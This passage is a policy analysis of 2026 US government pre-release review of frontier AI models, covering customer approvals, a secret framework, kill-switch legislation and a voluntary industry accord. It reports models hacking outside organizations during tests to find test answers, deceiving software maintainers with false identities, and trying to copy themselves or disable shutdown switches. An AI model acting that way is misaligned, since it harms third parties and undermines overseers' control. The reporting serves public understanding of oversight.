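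Officials didn't formally breach the order's clause against mandatory licensing, because they only made a request, and they didn't need a statute to do that. The request probably worked because officials had powers they hadn't used. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument on the grounds that OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor. The inference is fair, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to agree, since two weeks' delay would cost it much less than a shutdown after launch.

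### Criteria, appeals and equal treatment

A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had no way to learn whether it qualified. Officials published no criteria. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI didn't name its approved customers or say what kinds of organizations they were. There was no known way to appeal, and a rejected customer would have struggled to find a formal decision to challenge in court.

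One critic, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described this as "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, criticized it in a statement: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Associated Press reported her statement in a story that Broadband Breakfast ran as *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

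The Center for American Progress imagined the government secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this happened, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI could have checked, which is the weakness of the approval process.

It is also hard to tell whether officials treated the developers alike. On 22 June, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios reported in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) that it could not learn why OpenAI was free to release the update while Anthropic was still under export controls. The scores don't show that the two models were equally dangerous, because reproducing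 a known flaw is easier than finding and exploiting a new one, but they gave officials a reason to explain the different treatment.

The request to OpenAI, which became public three days later, weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. But it was only a request, while Anthropic received a binding letter that threatened criminal penalties. One reason could be that OpenAI had not yet released its model and was willing to wait, whereas Anthropic's was already in use.

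It is less clear whether customer approval applied to Google, Meta and xAI. Google and xAI had agreed to CAISI testing in May, but Meta had not. Press accounts of customer approval in June and July concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the other three had no comparable model ready for release, which would fit the Axios source's remark that customer approval was what happened with "models of that caliber". No threshold had been published, so a competitor couldn't know which models were covered.

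### Would a delay cost the American lead?

The request divided people who had worked for Trump. David Sacks, his former AI adviser and by then a leader of his council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that Trump had been right to seek victory in the AI race by being "pro-innovation". "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. On a podcast he blamed Amodei for alarming officials about Mythos, though he conceded there was "some truth" to the worry about its hacking abilities. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, complained that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules.

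Lutnick and the two White House offices were on the other side. Holmberg (2026) explained in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials worried foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit flaws the models found. Early access would give defenders time to patch the flaws first.

Business leaders and investors had mixed views. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, credited the speed of American progress partly to companies constantly overtaking one another, which waiting for government approval could slow. The investor Paul Kedrosky expected the delays to reduce the value of AI companies. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build with "a moving target". He was more concerned about not knowing when the next delay would come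 than about the length of the current one.

How much two weeks matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. Many of them release open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's safeguards. In late June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese models level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. But the research group Epoch AI later found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models still trailed by half a year or more in that field. Sebastian Raschka calculated a smaller gap in general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), with the best open model, which was Chinese, about three months behind the best closed ones.

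If the June evaluations were right, neither side had a good argument. The US had no lead in hacking ability for a delay to waste, and attackers could download a Chinese model equivalent to GPT-5.6. Holding back GPT-5.6 would only have kept it from defenders who weren't on the list.

Sacks's worry about this delay looks exaggerated on Epoch's figure. Thirteen days is less than a tenth of a six-month lead, and OpenAI could keep working on its next model during the delay. Chinese laboratories also can't train their models on GPT-5.6's answers until they can query it. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, and Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." But Kimi K3 came out within about a week of GPT-5.6's general release, so the preview is unlikely to have helped Moonshot much. His argument would be much stronger against repeated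 delays of unknown length, especially if customers turned to Chinese models while they waited. Chinese models were already gaining users that summer, mostly because they were cheap.

The GPT-5.6 preview's short length and small number of customers also weaken the patching argument. Two weeks is enough for a browser maker to fix a few serious flaws, but not for thousands of hospitals and utilities to install the patches. In November, open-source maintainers were still working through reports that Anthropic had sent them in the spring. The preview had about 20 customers and could protect widely used software only if those customers maintained it, and nobody has said whether they did.

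The preview made more sense as a test of safeguards. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to defeat them, and outside specialists continued to attack them during the preview. A serious weakness would have been easier to repair with 20 customers than with millions. That is a reasonable argument for a short preview, though testing safeguards doesn't require the government to approve each customer.

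### Approval of customers after July

Officials are known to have approved customers by name for two models, GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. It is much less certain that officials continued to approve customers this way.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report of 17 July that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Quartz (2026). A White House official again denied that the administration approves releases. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a system for handling reports of flaws, which is a different job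 from choosing customers.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first the company rated "critical" for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Altman confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the review was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it", and he called it a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

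OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies in its own trusted access program. It declined to name the companies. Forlini (2026) described the limit as OpenAI's decision in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was satisfied with the model's behavior. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model itself went to Daybreak organizations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days.

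So the public was to wait less time for Astra than for GPT-5.6, although Astra was the more dangerous model. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities instead of the whole model. Officials may still have influenced who got those abilities. The August framework was in place by then, but the administration kept its thresholds and its list of trusted partners from the public, Fortune (2026) reported.

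There is less evidence about Anthropic. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, a company spokesperson said it had worked "very closely with the White House" to release its models as quickly as possible, according to FedScoop. From October, security teams could apply to Anthropic for access to its stronger models, but it isn't clear whether officials also reviewed the applicants. Google announced an update to its leading model in the same week as Astra. No public account shows officials approving individual customers for a Google model, but the framework was unpublished, so outsiders might not have known if they had.

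## The unpublished testing framework and the security incidents of summer 2026

On Monday 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In the previous two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

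### What the August framework contains

Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings on 4 August or heard about them afterward. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5.6, is one whose weights the developer does not release.

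Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition, according to the people who spoke to Axios and a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A company with the fourth-best coding model can't tell from these terms whether it is covered, and a model that is state-of-the-art in August may no longer be by December. The classified threshold for hacking ability may determine coverage in practice, but officials share it only with developers and researchers they choose. It is also unclear whether "national security risk" means hacking alone, as in the June order, or could include help with biological weapons.

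The model would stay in a high-security environment during the government's 30 days of access, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would review it. They encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, and many companies with less advanced systems expected that they would be left out.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. That would be a large concession, because AI companies use their unreleased models internally, for example to write code. But the June order called for protection against misuse by insiders while the government has a model, so the limit may apply only to federal employees. This second reading seems more likely because the program is voluntary, and few developers would agree to stop using their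 best model for a month.

The framework does not cover open models, and one clause rules out reading it as a restriction on them after release. Officials told companies that the framework might later include open models, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. McCabe, Isaac and colleagues (2026) reported in *White House readies AI framework to review security risks*, a New York Times story, that the open models that most worried officials came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which were unlikely to submit anything to an American review. The government can still download and test those models.

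The exclusion matters more for open models made in the United States, by companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Google. The weeks before an open model's release are the last chance to act on a bad test result. Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press on 14 August that the review should cover open-weight models. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that later sued to obtain the framework, submitted his article to a court.

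### What the companies negotiated

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft before the deadline and commented on it together. They asked to continue A/B testing while developing models, without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. A/B testing means giving two versions of a product to different groups of users and comparing the results. Each test gives some of the public a slightly new model, so a strict rule might have required a separate review for each test.

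This is the only change the companies are known to have won. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported for Defense One that technology companies were pitching safety measures to the White House to keep their federal contracts. Nolan wrote that the companies at the 4 August meeting had agreed to the framework, but the White House announced no agreement and no company has publicly described one. So the companies probably accepted the secure storage, the logs and the limits on access in private, and outsiders cannot check whether they comply.

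It was also unclear who was in charge of the reviews. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, the National Cyber Director's office, Commerce, Treasury and the Pentagon shared oversight of AI. Officials defended this arrangement by saying that the technology affects many industries. Much of the AI industry would have preferred to deal with CAISI, which already had agreements with five developers. But the White House had told CAISI to delete its May announcement of the three newest agreements, stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. According to KQ2's copy of the CNN story, some officials wanted the NSA to handle the testing instead, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff for it.

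### The meeting of 4 August and the case for secrecy

The White House held staff-level meetings with the industry on Tuesday 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia sent representatives, according to McCabe and colleagues. Sources told Forlini that several smaller companies also attended (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were there. The White House published no list of attendees. Attendees gave feedback on the framework, although an official had called it complete the day before.

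Trump's June order classified the hacking benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two other defenses of the secrecy: national security, and that the document was still changing. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, was the only person to give a statement under her own name. She praised companies that take part for "putting American innovation, security, and cyber defense first", but did not explain why the rules were private.

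Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right to separate the two, because a hostile government would learn much more from the benchmark than from rules on who keeps the access logs or how a developer can object to a decision. The argument that the document was still changing is also weak, because agencies often publish drafts so that people can suggest changes.

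A columnist at Semafor offered a kinder explanation: "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, officials had not worked out how to evaluate frontier models, and critics were imagining a detailed secret system. The undefined terms fit this explanation, as does the framework's length, which turned out to be seven pages. But if the framework contained so little, publishing it would have done the White House no harm beyond some embarrassment.

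### Who objected

Smaller and open-model developers disagreed about whether the exclusion helped or hurt them. McCabe and colleagues pointed out that it could benefit companies trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, because they would face no review. Some of the developers told Nolan they feared customers would instead move toward "government-approved" closed models, and they did not know whether they could submit an open model for review. Their fear is reasonable if companies advertise their reviews, and Altman later told the public that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra.

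Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan also noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Nvidia and Meta, which both make open models, attended, so the complaint applies mainly to developers without a Washington office.

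Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had written to the administration on 3 August. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. They wanted a public answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that unpredictable rules could push businesses toward Chinese models, a risk discussed in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan wanted the work moved to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

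Critics on the right made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

Allied governments said little in public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Britain had less reason to worry than most, because its AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that July.

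### The models that attacked outside organizations

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the company during a test of their hacking skills. Semafor reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July in an analysis published on 4 August.

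OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on the first day of the attack, after the government had tested it further. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributed the hack to that model, and Nolan reported that an unreleased model was also involved. If both are right, the government had just finished examining one of the two models used in the attack. The testers had been checking whether the safeguards would stop a customer from misusing the model, and no customer was involved in the attack, so it doesn't show that they did poor work.

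Anthropic then reviewed the past behavior of its own models and disclosed on 31 July that they had broken into three organizations. On 4 August, the day of the White House meetings, OpenAI reported smaller attacks that its models had carried out while other organizations were testing them. One of those organizations, AISI, reported 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

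In AISI's tests, the models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used deception on the people who maintain real software there. They also sent deceptive emails. AISI said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not 19 separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Without knowing how long AISI tested each model, one can infer little from the difference between 17 and two about which is more dangerous.

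The same week, Meta became the third large developer to have such an incident. Nolan, citing The Information, reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company's systems and made changes there without permission. By 10 September, Anthropic had revealed another hacking incident. The title of a video accompanying CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* called it "the fourth of its kind".

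The later cases affected public bodies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a California court in November against five developers, cites news reports of 23 September about an Australian government health database and the University of New Mexico's digital library. The plaintiffs want to win a lawsuit, so their more dramatic allegations, including that companies were investigating thousands of incidents, need to be treated with caution.

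| Disclosed or reported | Developer | Who was affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it; Hugging Face published an analysis two weeks later |
| 31 July | Anthropic | Three organizations | Anthropic announced it after reviewing earlier model behavior |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Targets of smaller attacks during outside tests | OpenAI's blog |
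| Early August | Anthropic and OpenAI | GitHub and software maintainers | AISI's blog |
| Early August | Meta | An unnamed company | The Information's report |
| By 10 September | Anthropic | A further target | Anthropic revealed it |
| 23 September | OpenAI | An Australian health database; a university library that a model tried to enter | The BBC and The New York Times |

Most of these disclosures came from the developers or their testers. That is to their credit, but the public record therefore depends on what they noticed and chose to report. According to the November complaint, OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until days after it happened.

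McCabe and colleagues reported that the incidents made the administration more anxious to review models. But the framework's 1 August deadline was set before the first incident, and press accounts of the August meetings mention no penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic. In June the government had banned exports of Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, but as far as is known it sent OpenAI no similar letter after break-ins at a real company. One explanation is that export controls would not have affected a test that OpenAI was running itself. Still, it is hard to find a consistent rule behind the two responses.

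### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

The framework focuses on what a model can do. A hacking benchmark, for example, might show that a model can break into a hospital's records when told to. But the models that attacked Hugging Face did so without being asked, in order to do well on a different task. Two models with the same score could behave very differently in that situation, so the government also needs to know how often a model exceeds its instructions and whether the developer would notice.

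Timing is also a problem, because officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release, while developers start testing them much earlier. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was reportedly unreleased. A developer could follow the framework fully and still hand over its model months after an early version had attacked someone during internal tests.

More testing can also cause more accidents, because testers often weaken a model's safeguards and some tests need internet access. In July, AISI weakened safeguards and allowed internet access, and got results that its researchers said they did not fully understand. It is now building new network controls and monitoring its tests live. If the reports are accurate, secure storage and access logs would give the American reviews some of the same protection.

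Nothing reported about the framework assigns the duties that would arise if a model caused harm during a test. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 October, and eight days later a contractor asks it to break into a practice network. The model instead gets into a university's payroll system and copies the bank details of 4,000 employees. The classified benchmark shows that the model is good at hacking, but somebody still has to stop the test and warn the university, and somebody has to pay for the damage. The developer also has to decide whether to release the model in November as planned, which the June order would allow.

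Existing criminal law is an awkward substitute because the federal hacking law generally applies only when someone intended the access. A careless test is more likely to lead to a civil lawsuit, in which the university would have to show that the developer or contractor should have prevented the harm.

A piece published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the leaked contents did not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety. Lindsay Gorman, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that the framework did not seriously deal with what the limits on advanced AI should be. Most of the text is still secret, so these criticisms could be partly wrong. But the known definition of a covered model and the 30-day period would be strange choices for rules meant to deal with accidents in testing.

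### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill that deals with such accidents more directly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. They would also have to report incidents, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a Politico story on Lieu's website.

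After consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use the switch. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of computing power. California's SB 53 applies the same $500 million threshold to a company's total revenue.

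The power to order a shutdown might not have applied in July. Tom's Hardware says the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which would exclude a model still in testing. A story in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers more broadly to systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Even on the broader reading, officials would have had to treat a break-in at one AI company as a sign of catastrophe. They would also have had to know about it, and if OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over, no order could have come in time. The duty to report incidents would probably have been more useful, because other companies and their testers could have learned of the attack sooner.

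Semafor raised a different doubt. Models can take into account that someone may switch them off, and in tests some have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch. This is a reason to build the switch into the computers and networks that run a model, where the model has less influence over it. It isn't a good argument against having a switch, because a developer with no way to stop its model is in a worse position.

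One argument for the bill in the sponsors' press release, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, is that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that gets out of control. This is a better argument than the claim, by a supporter quoted in the release, that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would "ship faster" and win customers. If that were entirely true, companies would build the switches without a law. People who objected to the improvised export ban in June also have a reason to like the bill, because it would create a specific legal basis for emergency action against a model.

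Moran had proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before any of the attacks. Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) summarizes a CNBC interview on 6 August in which Lieu said Congress had to finish the kill switch bill in 2026. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

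### Whether the framework has been published or used

CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September. Protect Democracy had requested its text, participants and legal basis from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but has exceptions for secrets. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that neither Treasury nor the Commerce bureau that handles export controls had acknowledged the request by the end of August.

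Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without any authority from Congress. The group wanted a quick ruling because new models were already "moving through the secret review process", according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

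The White House science office soon released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they showed only that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. The administration still declined to hand over the main documents on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came a month after Trump and company leaders publicly signed a separate set of voluntary standards, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported.

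The refusal was more informative than the 132 pages, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, describes the list. It covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which was the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the framework and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse
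- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared to use "a covered model" before its release

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the August answer in which the White House official treated the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may be classified, in which case they could normally release the rest. The government says that no part of any of the 30 records can be separated out and released. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on that claim in the court documents it reviewed.

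The 28 messages are the best evidence that officials kept approving customers after GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. Some probably concern those two models, since the earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview, but the latest is from more than six weeks after officials finished the framework. The government said it withheld the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, which also matches OpenAI's description of how it got approval in June.

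No agency has publicly named a model that went through the August framework, but GPT-6 Astra is the most likely candidate. Altman visited the White House shortly before the 4 August meetings to present Astra and discuss its testing, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Astra was released in early September, within the period that the messages cover. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said that the administration's review of Astra followed the framework, but a threshold that excluded a model with Astra's hacking abilities would cover very few models.

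## The September 2026 accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump posted it on Truth Social that night, whereas the administration had kept its August framework secret. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

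### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the company intends) during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and, in response to the summer's break-ins, says that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In practice, a company needs software that monitors a model during a test and cuts its network connection if it accesses a system it shouldn't.

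The second layer is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure any problems are fixed. The team might simulate escapes and count how many the monitoring software catches. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external reviewer, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

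Suppose a company gives a new model a hacking exercise, and the model reaches the open internet through a tool that downloads software, then breaks into an outside computer. The monitoring software should detect this and cut the connection. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover the gap in its next round of checks. Three months later, the outside auditor may find that the team closed that gap but missed a similar one in another tool. The board committee reads both reports and asks the chief executive when the repair will be ready. The accord doesn't require anyone to warn the computer's owner or tell the government.

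Large companies guard against accounting fraud in much the same way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a board committee hears from both. Congress made much of this compulsory for listed companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The accord copies this structure but omits the published standards that financial auditors follow, the federal board that inspects their work, and the prison terms that executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts.

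The accord also sets no penalties or dates and puts nobody in charge of enforcement. A company whose auditor found a serious fault could release the model the next day, as long as it was working on a repair. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass.

Some of the signatories would struggle to carry out parts of the accord. Meta and Nvidia have released the weights of some models, and a developer can't monitor a copy running on somebody else's computers. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors if he disagrees with their safety committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by CP24, reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised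 to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024.

### How the accord came about

By mid-September several technology executives were asking Washington for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their "increasingly urgent warnings" running into "political intransigence". Amodei was among the most outspoken advocates of slowing AI development. The public seemed to agree. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said slowing down would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

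On 28 September, the day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

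The idea for the accord reportedly came from Zuckerberg. The week before the signing, he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a White House state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and the two discussed AI. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump and sent a draft to the other guests, while Huang helped gather support. Semafor published this account, citing three unnamed sources, and five people gave Politico a similar one, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

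If these reports are right, one of the companies bound by the accord wrote the first draft. That may explain why the accord sets no terms for the companies' dealings with the government. Under the June order, a developer could offer officials a model before its release, but the accord gives the government no access to models and no say over customers. It also contains no commitment to slow down.

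The executives agreed to the text at a lunch in the East Room on 29 September. Trump then took them out to the White House driveway and answered reporters' questions on safety and data centers for about half an hour. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies build their own models but earn far more by selling other developers' models through their cloud services. Amazon's absence from the signatories is a little awkward, since its warning about Fable 5 in June had led to the export ban. Sam Altman didn't sign for OpenAI, perhaps because he was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day.

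The signatories and Trump's advisers disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei told reporters that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion". David Sacks treated the matter as largely finished, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's text is compatible with Amodei's view, since it leaves open the possibility that it will eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

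### The bill that one senator stopped

Within hours of the signing, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. Unanimous consent saves weeks of debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Warner promised to keep pushing, but he expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the midterm elections on 3 November, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

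Cruz's objection matters more than one senator's usually would because he chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. But senators never voted on the bill, so his objection is not evidence that most of them opposed it.

Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked for unanimous consent to his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, and another senator had blocked it in the same way, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill was separate from the House bill with a similar purpose.

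Senators from both parties were also negotiating a larger bill. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, Stan wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters. The bill offered something to each side of the 2025 argument over state laws, because the industry would get a single national rule and its critics would get one that the government could enforce.

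*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by the morning of the lunch, and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson, who stood beside Trump on the driveway, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. No bill was likely to pass soon, so the practical alternative to the accord that autumn was to leave each company to its own policies.

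### China, distillation and a channel for incidents

The usual argument against binding rules is that they would help China catch up. On 8 September, three American security agencies published an advisory on one way China was doing so. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the answers of American models (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

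Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

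How much a safety review would set the United States back relative to China depends partly on who is right. If Chinese developers rely mostly on answers from American models, a month's delay before an American release also delays them by up to a month, but if they are advancing mainly through their own research, they would keep progressing while an American company waited. The official has an interest in blaming distillation, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down, so neither account settles the question.

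The accord doesn't cover distillation. The first layer covers how models behave, not who is copying them, and a company would detect distillation mostly by looking for groups of accounts sending enormous numbers of similar requests.

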